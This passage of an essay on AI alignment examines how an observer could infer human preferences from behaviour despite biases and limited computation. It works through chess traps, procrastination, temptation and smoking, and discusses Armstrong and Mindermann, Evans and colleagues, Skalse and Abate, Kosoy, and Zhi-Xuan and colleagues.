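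The best case on the other side is that anyone who asks what an AI system should do for a person has already accepted a model in which that person is an agent. Kosoy points out that words like "aligned" and "safe" make sense only if people have more or less well-defined values. The model needn't be exact, just as astronomers can talk sensibly about the sun's centre of mass although nobody can say precisely which particles belong to the sun.

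This reply is strong against the negated pair. Wanting something means, at least in part, tending to bring it about. If a person would bring about the opposite of R in every circumstance, it is hard to see what "wants R" could still mean. A reader of Armstrong's made a similar point about temperature. A scale can give hotter things higher or lower numbers, and neither scale is simpler, but some things are still hotter than others. In the same way, (p, R) and (−p, −R) may be two notations for one person. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer would not describe humans as having any specific preferences, and that it is enough that humans can define them through their own empathy and reflection.

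The temperature analogy doesn't cover the left turn at the fourth fork. What a helper should do there depends on whether the turn was a mistake or a preference, so the two readings differ in more than notation. The question's meaning seems to include the assumption that systems tend to get what they want. It doesn't include how limited they are, or in what way, and those limits determine which actions count as mistakes. Two observers who know the whole policy but penalise computation differently could disagree forever about whether the left turn was a mistake. I think Armstrong and Mindermann are right on this narrower point.

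### Where the assumptions could come from

The practical question is how many assumptions an observer needs. Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples suffice, such as "the anchoring bias is a bias". Once an algorithm has a rough idea of what a preference is, it can learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. Without that idea, it can treat a psychology paper only as more human behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic scenario, the examples don't generalise, because preferences and biases share the same machinery in the brain. He considers the anchoring bias formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias. A more intelligent algorithm wouldn't help, because preferences and biases would be poorly separated categories.

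Another source of assumptions is the agent's internal workings. One program for Alice might estimate her chances from the cards and call if they are good. Another might estimate them from Bob's manner and call if they are bad. The two programs act alike in this hand, but reading them would show which Alice wants money, provided that the parts of each program represent what their names suggest. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong considers people's internal models of themselves and others the most promising source of assumptions. He accepts that two people with the same policy could then have different preferences, which means that goals cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

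Many AI developers infer objectives from people's ratings and comparisons instead of demonstrations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result among the difficulties of using demonstrations. But giving a rating is also behaviour, which some planner produces from the rater's preferences. A reader of Armstrong's 2020 article suggested comparing the two kinds of data. People often approve of more patient choices than they make, so the difference might reveal a bias. This works only if people's choices and approval reflect the same preferences, which neither kind of data can show.

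## Modelling human irrationality

To tell a person's mistakes from their preferences, an observer needs a model of how people make mistakes. Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, with worse ones exponentially less likely. Another approach adds particular biases to the model, such as impatience or overconfidence. A third treats the person as maximising utility with limited time, memory and information. All three can fit the same behaviour and still lead to different conclusions about what the person wants.

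### A chess novice and a trap

Légal's mate is a chess trap in which White lets Black take the queen. If Black takes it, White gives check, Black's king has only one square to move to, and White's next move is checkmate. Black could have captured a knight instead and ended up only a pawn behind. A novice takes the queen and loses, then does the same in four later games.

Suppose that capturing the knight gives the novice a 40% chance of winning and that β is 10. Under noisy rationality, the novice then has a 1.8% chance of preferring the queen to the knight, and about a 2 in a billion chance of doing so five times out of five. A contrived utility function that counts being checkmated in this trap as a win makes the five choices almost certain. It fits them 29 bits better than the goal of winning does, so the observer would adopt it unless its description were at least 29 bits longer. The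 noise model also makes any two blunders equally likely if they reduce the chance of winning by the same amount, but this novice never leaves a queen where the opponent can simply take it.

The observer could instead model the novice as having a short planning horizon. Suppose the novice looks two moves ahead, counting the moves of both sides, and adds up the captured pieces on the usual scale, where a queen is worth 9, a knight or bishop 3 and a pawn 1. Taking the queen then seems to gain 8 points, because White's check captures a pawn, while taking the knight gains nothing, because White captures a bishop in return. The checkmate comes on the fourth move, beyond the horizon. This one assumption explains all five losses while still modelling the novice as wanting to win.

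A maximiser with limited time would also take the queen, but its horizon would depend on circumstances. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking four moves ahead instead of two means examining 900 times as many positions. The maximiser would look further and leave the queen alone if it had an hour instead of a minute, or if it were warned that the position was dangerous. Extra time makes no difference if the horizon is a fixed bias, so an observer can test the two explanations by changing how much time the player has.

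### A task put off every day

Suppose a person puts off a task for thirty days in a row, although it takes 5 units of effort and brings a benefit of 12 the next day. If an observer assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, this delay is about 150 billion times as likely if the person values the benefit at 0 as if they value it at 12. An observer who started with equal probabilities for these two possibilities would become almost certain that the person doesn't care about the task.

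The bias called *hyperbolic discounting* can explain the delay. In its simplest form, people divide the value of anything d days away by 1 + d, so value falls steeply at first and slowly later. The table shows what each option is worth to the person on any given day, and what it would be worth if the effort were 7.

| Option | Effort of 5 | Effort of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Do it today | −5 + 12/2 = 1 | −7 + 12/2 = −1 |
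| Do it tomorrow | −5/2 + 12/3 = 1.5 | −7/2 + 12/3 = 0.5 |
| Never do it | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, the best day to do the task is tomorrow, and repeating the calculation tomorrow gives the same answer. Someone with a constant discount factor would not keep putting the task off like this, because they would do it today if it were worth doing and otherwise not do it at all.

A maximiser with limited foresight delays the task because they wrongly forecast their own behaviour. With an effort of 5, the person believes they will do the task tomorrow. If they realised they would postpone it again, they would see that the choice is between today and never, and they would do it today. With an effort of 7, the person behaves identically for thirty days, but the same insight wouldn't help because they prefer never doing the task to doing it today. Only a binding promise to do it tomorrow would get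 it done.

An observer who knows the whole policy can tell both of them from someone who doesn't value the task. Either of them would rather be bound to do it tomorrow than never do it, while someone who gets nothing from the task would refuse to be bound.

### Inferring temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs to Bayesian inference of preferences. Its agents walk around a small map looking for a place to eat. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She is *naive*, meaning that she plans as if her preferences won't change when she gets near the shop. Beth has similar tastes but is *sophisticated*, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route around the shop.

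The observer starts with a uniform prior over the agent's utilities, beliefs, discount rate and noise level, and considers whether the agent is naive, is sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. The observer infers from Alice's walk that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she gave in to the doughnuts.

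The researchers then asked people to explain the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people who had seen the agent choose the café twice before gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, people who knew nothing of the agent's past wrote their own explanations, and more often mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing that a closer doughnut shop was open, or a simple preference for one shop. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation explains the walks only within a narrow range of utilities.

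The third experiment is the most relevant to goal inference. An agent chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, taking Beth's detour. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. This is weaker support than it looks, because if each person gave one answer, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points and people may have been evenly divided. The two figures also measure different things, since 50 people who were each 59% sure would all have answered "the café".

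Human judgement was the only available standard, because nobody knows an imaginary agent's real preferences. The model also defines the agent's preference as its utility before discounting, so the temptation of the doughnuts is a bias by definition.

### When a bias helps the observer

To get around the missing standard, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people whose rewards they had chosen themselves. They took the equation a perfect planner uses to calculate the value of each state and changed one part at a time. Changing the transition probabilities gives an optimist or someone who overestimates their control over events, and shortening the horizon gives a short-sighted planner. They produced eight kinds of imperfect planner, each with a bias of adjustable strength.

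They tested these planners in 20 random environments with 64 possible reward functions each. For seven of the eight kinds, behaviour at some strength of irrationality revealed more about the rewards than a perfect planner's behaviour did. The exception was a planner that weighs losses more heavily than gains.

The reason is that a perfect planner may do the same thing whatever it wants. In a simulated driving task, a car had to merge into traffic, and the driver had one of four reward functions, so identifying the right one takes 2 bits. Converted to bits, the observer learned this much from each driver:

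| Planning horizon (steps) | Information about the reward (bits) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.006 |

Drivers with the longest horizon merged in roughly the same way under all four reward functions. Drivers with shorter horizons who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road, which revealed that preference.

The observer needs the right model of a bias to benefit from it. When Chan and colleagues assumed that all the simulated people were noisily rational, inference was often worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to take into account. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the larger reward can't be much better. The postponed task has the same structure. Keeping the prior of one half gives a log loss of 1 bit there,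 while assuming noise gives about 37 bits.

In many cases, models that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength did better than models that assumed noise, as did models that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. These were small simulations with a short list of possible rewards, and each simulated person had only one bias. Real people have several at once, some of which researchers may not have identified.

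### Learning the bias from data

An observer could try to learn a person's biases along with their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out if the person could be using any planner, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They also assume either that the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

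Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards. One planned perfectly, five had a bias, and each of the six also had a noisy version. A neural network learned to imitate their planning from 8,000 demonstrations. In the first method, 7,000 of these came with known rewards. In the second, none did, and the researchers first trained the network on a simulated perfect planner. They then worked backwards through the network to infer the rewards, and measured how much of the maximum true reward a planner could earn by pursuing the inferred ones. The table gives averages calculated from their results.

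| Observer's model of the person | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learns the planner, starting from a perfect one | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Assumes near-perfect planning, with an exact calculation instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

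Learning the planner did best overall. For people without noise, it did no better than assuming perfect planning, although five of the six had a bias. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a biased person who eventually reaches the best square still shows the observer where it is. Learning helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters. For the noisy naive discounter, the observer earned 98.5% with a planner learned from known rewards and 77.3% by assuming noisy rationality.

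They conclude that the errors introduced by the network outweigh the benefit of learning. The results support this only for people without noise, where the exact calculation reached 96%. With noise, the exact calculation did badly because it assumed the wrong kind of person.

Without a starting point near perfect planning, the second method earned between −4% and 3% of the maximum reward. The network still predicted the person's moves on new grids at least as well as before, so the failure was in separating behaviour into planner and reward, as expected from the theorem.

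### How small errors in the model can mislead

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much errors in the model distort the inferred rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define when a model is robust to such errors. Let f be the rule the observer assumes leads from rewards to behaviour, and g the true rule. The main condition for f to be *ε-robust* to g is that whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε. Here R₁ is the reward function the observer infers and R₂ is the true one.

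The definition needs a measure of distance that reflects preferences rather than the size of the numbers. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 changes the numbers a lot but leaves the person's preferences the same, while a tiny reward function and its negative are numerically close but represent opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate therefore remove the differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies, rescale what is left, and then compare the results. The resulting distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if one is the negative of the other.

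They conclude that very mild errors in f can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards. For example, suppose a mouse with a discount factor of 0.9 always heads for a larder, where cheese is worth 1 at every step, and the observer believes the factor is 0.89. The observer cannot detect potential shaping, so may add 0.89·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the rewards for any Φ. Let Φ be 1,000 for the larder and 0 elsewhere. With the true factor of 0.9, the addition that leaves the mouse's best behaviour unchanged is 0.9·Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The observer's addition is 10 lower than this for every step that ends in the larder, which outweighs the cheese. A helper who pursued the inferred rewards with the correct discount factor would keep the mouse out of the larder.

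An observer who expects rewards to be small would never choose such a large Φ. Robustness is defined by the worst case over all the reward functions that the observer allows, so a prior that excludes some of them can reduce the danger. Chan and colleagues could report that roughly correct models often do well because they averaged over short lists of moderate rewards, and an average can be good even when the worst case is very bad.

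The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares how much misspecification the standard models tolerate. Perfect planning tolerates none, noisy rationality tolerates many kinds, and maximum causal entropy lies in between. The paper classes an inferred reward function only as equivalent to the true one or not, so it doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones.

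### Kosoy's three sources of error

Kosoy doesn't think that irrational behaviour shows people to have no utility function. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she suspects that much of the research behind this claim would fail to replicate. She also points out that we recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and that learning about a mistake makes people behave differently unless it is too minor to bother with. She divides such behaviour into three parts:

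- effects of limited computation or information
- errors that vanish in the relevant limit, for example as experience grows
- random noise, or some other effect that is not part of the person's way of thinking

The chess novice's short horizon belongs to the first group. A beginner's misjudgement of a bishop's strength may belong to the second, if the harm it does per game shrinks towards zero over a long career. Letting go of a piece on the wrong square belongs to the third. Her argument from recognition works well for the trap, because a novice who has had it explained stops taking the queen. It works less well for the postponed task, because many people know exactly what they are doing when they put something off, and do it again the next day.

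Her measure of goal-directedness needs no list of biases, because it depends on the person's behaviour only through the resource cost of doing as well. In the invented game with short rules, the goal of winning and the prior together take 1,023 bits. A program that looks two moves ahead has a resource cost of 1,330 bits. If no program with a lower resource cost wins as often, a novice who plays like this program scores 1,330 − 1,023 = 307 bits for wanting to win, while the perfect player scores up to 597. The novice's score for wanting to lose is close to zero, since a program that plays the first legal move it finds loses at least as often.

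The observer might still try a goal that rewards the novice's usual mistake. Suppose that counting one particular defeat as a win takes 40 more bits to describe, which brings the explanation to 1,063 bits. The novice's own program is always among the competitors, so any goal scores at most 1,330 bits minus the length of the explanation. This goal therefore can't score more than 267 bits. The mistake already follows from a simple way of playing, so a goal that rewards it takes longer to describe and explains nothing further.

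The score still misses a goal when much simpler behaviour would achieve it better, as with the elaborate but ineffective diet. Someone who postpones a task for thirty days scores about zero for wanting it done, even if they sincerely want it, because "do the task now" is a very short program that would serve the goal better. The observer would have to infer the goal from other behaviour, such as the promises the person would sign.

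### The same person with more computing power

Kosoy's superimitation is meant to pursue a person's goals as the person would with better computing hardware. She expects to study a limit in which both the person and the imitator can run every computation, with the imitator approaching that limit faster. Mistakes that disappear as computing power grows do not become part of the goal. An imitator with 900 times the novice's computing power would look four moves ahead and refuse the queen.

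The outcome for the postponed task depends on how much effort the task takes. If the effort is 5, the imitator realises with more thought that putting the task off until tomorrow means never doing it, so it does the task today. If the effort is 7, the person still prefers never doing the task to doing it today, however long they think, even though yesterday they wanted to do it today. A faster computer doesn't settle which day's preference the imitator should follow.

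Kosoy suggests that preferences that change over time may require an extension to the framework, or may need no special treatment because a person's successive selves behave like a single agent. Selves that reason alike can expect to reach the same decision, so each can choose as if choosing for all of them, which she calls superrationality. This works when the task takes an effort of 5, because doing it is worth 1 to each self and never doing it is worth 0. At an effort of 7, doing it today is worth −1 to today's self, 0.5 to yesterday's and 0.67 to the self of the day before. The total is positive only if at least two earlier selves are counted, and somebody has to decide how many to count because the person's choices don't determine it.

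### Measuring the limits

Resource rationality is psychologists' version of the idea that biases come from limited computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for inferring preferences. The paper cites work arguing that people fear extreme events too much because of how the mind samples possibilities when it can consider only a few, and that habits let people avoid planning when time is short.

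They see two advantages over a list of biases. A list may omit something important, whereas the principle suggests new deviations that researchers can test. The principle also lets an observer give more weight to decisions a person thought about for longer. A novice's move after ten minutes is better evidence of what they want than one made in two seconds.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that this assumption, unlike a preference for simplicity, may avoid the result of Armstrong and Mindermann. It excludes a planner that always does its worst, because limited resources would not make someone reliably choose the worst option. But, like Kosoy's measure, it does so by assuming that people aim at what they want, which is a normative assumption.

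Observers also need to know how limited a person is, and data can help them estimate this if they already know the person's goal. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) assumes that human chess players all want to win and estimates how much each can compute. Models that searched through possible continuations predicted the players' next moves better than one that only imitated moves. The same approach hardly helped in a communication game with three possible referents. A model that estimated a computing budget for each skill level was 84.0% accurate, compared with 83.9% for one that estimated a noise level and 83.3% for one with no budget.

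An observer could then assume the search budget estimated from chess when inferring a player's goals elsewhere. If a player usually looks two moves ahead, the observer can discount their failure to foresee a third step in another game. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they use rules of thumb suited to each. A budget measured in chess may therefore be little help in predicting how someone plans their savings.

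Alice's doughnuts illustrate Armstrong and Mindermann's objection that our goals are not evolution's. A taste for sugar and fat may have been an easy and reliable guide to nourishment for her ancestors. An observer who takes survival as her goal would treat her liking for doughnuts as an outdated shortcut, and a helper would correct it, even though she may simply like them.

The objection is strong against accounts that derive a person's goals and limits together from what was useful in the past, but much weaker against a search budget measured in chess, where the rules fix the goal. But people pursue most of what they care about outside such games, where no rules specify what they are trying to do.

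### Craving and regret

Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what they value.

Each way of modelling irrationality has trouble with addiction to smoking. Noisy rationality implies that someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day wants to smoke. Hyperbolic discounting fits better, since the cigarette is close and the illness far away, but the observer then has to decide that the preference before discounting is the real one. More computing power may not help, because many smokers already know the consequences. Kosoy's third group includes effects that are not part of a person's way of thinking, and craving might be one of them, depending on where the observer draws the boundary of the agent. The chemistry of addiction interferes with the person's goals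 if it lies outside that boundary, but is one of the sources of those goals if it lies inside.

Regret is ambiguous evidence of a person's preferences because it can have several causes. The novice regrets taking the queen because they have learned something, and would refuse it next time. A gambler may regret losing a bet that was a good one when they made it. A smoker's regret in the evening may mean that the cigarettes were a mistake, or only that the pleasure is over and the harm remains. An observer could ask whether the smoker would pay in the morning to have the cigarettes locked away. If the smoker would pay every morning and break the lock every afternoon, the observer would still have to choose between two stable but conflicting preferences.

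### People without a single utility function

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people may not have a utility function at all, even a hidden one behind their errors. Their example is a person choosing between staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better and yet not consider them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap*, and cite experiments that found such gaps in some people's preferences.

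A gap differs from indifference in how small changes affect the person's preference. If someone valued the two countries exactly equally, an extra $100 for moving would make them prefer to move. Someone with a gap would still have no preference. Suppose this person is as likely to stay as to move, with or without the $100. An observer who assumes noisy rationality has to conclude that $100 is worth nothing to them, but they would still pick up a $100 note in the street, so no single utility function fits both behaviours.

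They also hold that people construct preferences from reasons. In their view, a person first judges the options by separate standards, such as freedom and security, then weighs these judgements against each other as far as they can, and only then decides. A choice shows how the weighing came out on that occasion, but not the reasons, which would determine what the person would say about a third country.

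Kosoy replies that she prefers to start with the simplest model, a person with one utility function, and to complicate it only when researchers understand it well and can see that it fails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept utility functions as approximations, which they value because they are compact. The approximation should do little harm when the options differ greatly by every standard the person cares about, as they do for the chess novice who wants to win and is about to be checkmated.

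Inferring a single utility function does harm when the observer is a helper that has to act. The helper would move the person abroad, or keep them at home, because of a difference in utility that exists only in the model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest utilities that take a range of values instead. A helper using them could decline the trap whenever every value in the range favours declining it, and leave the choice of country to the person.
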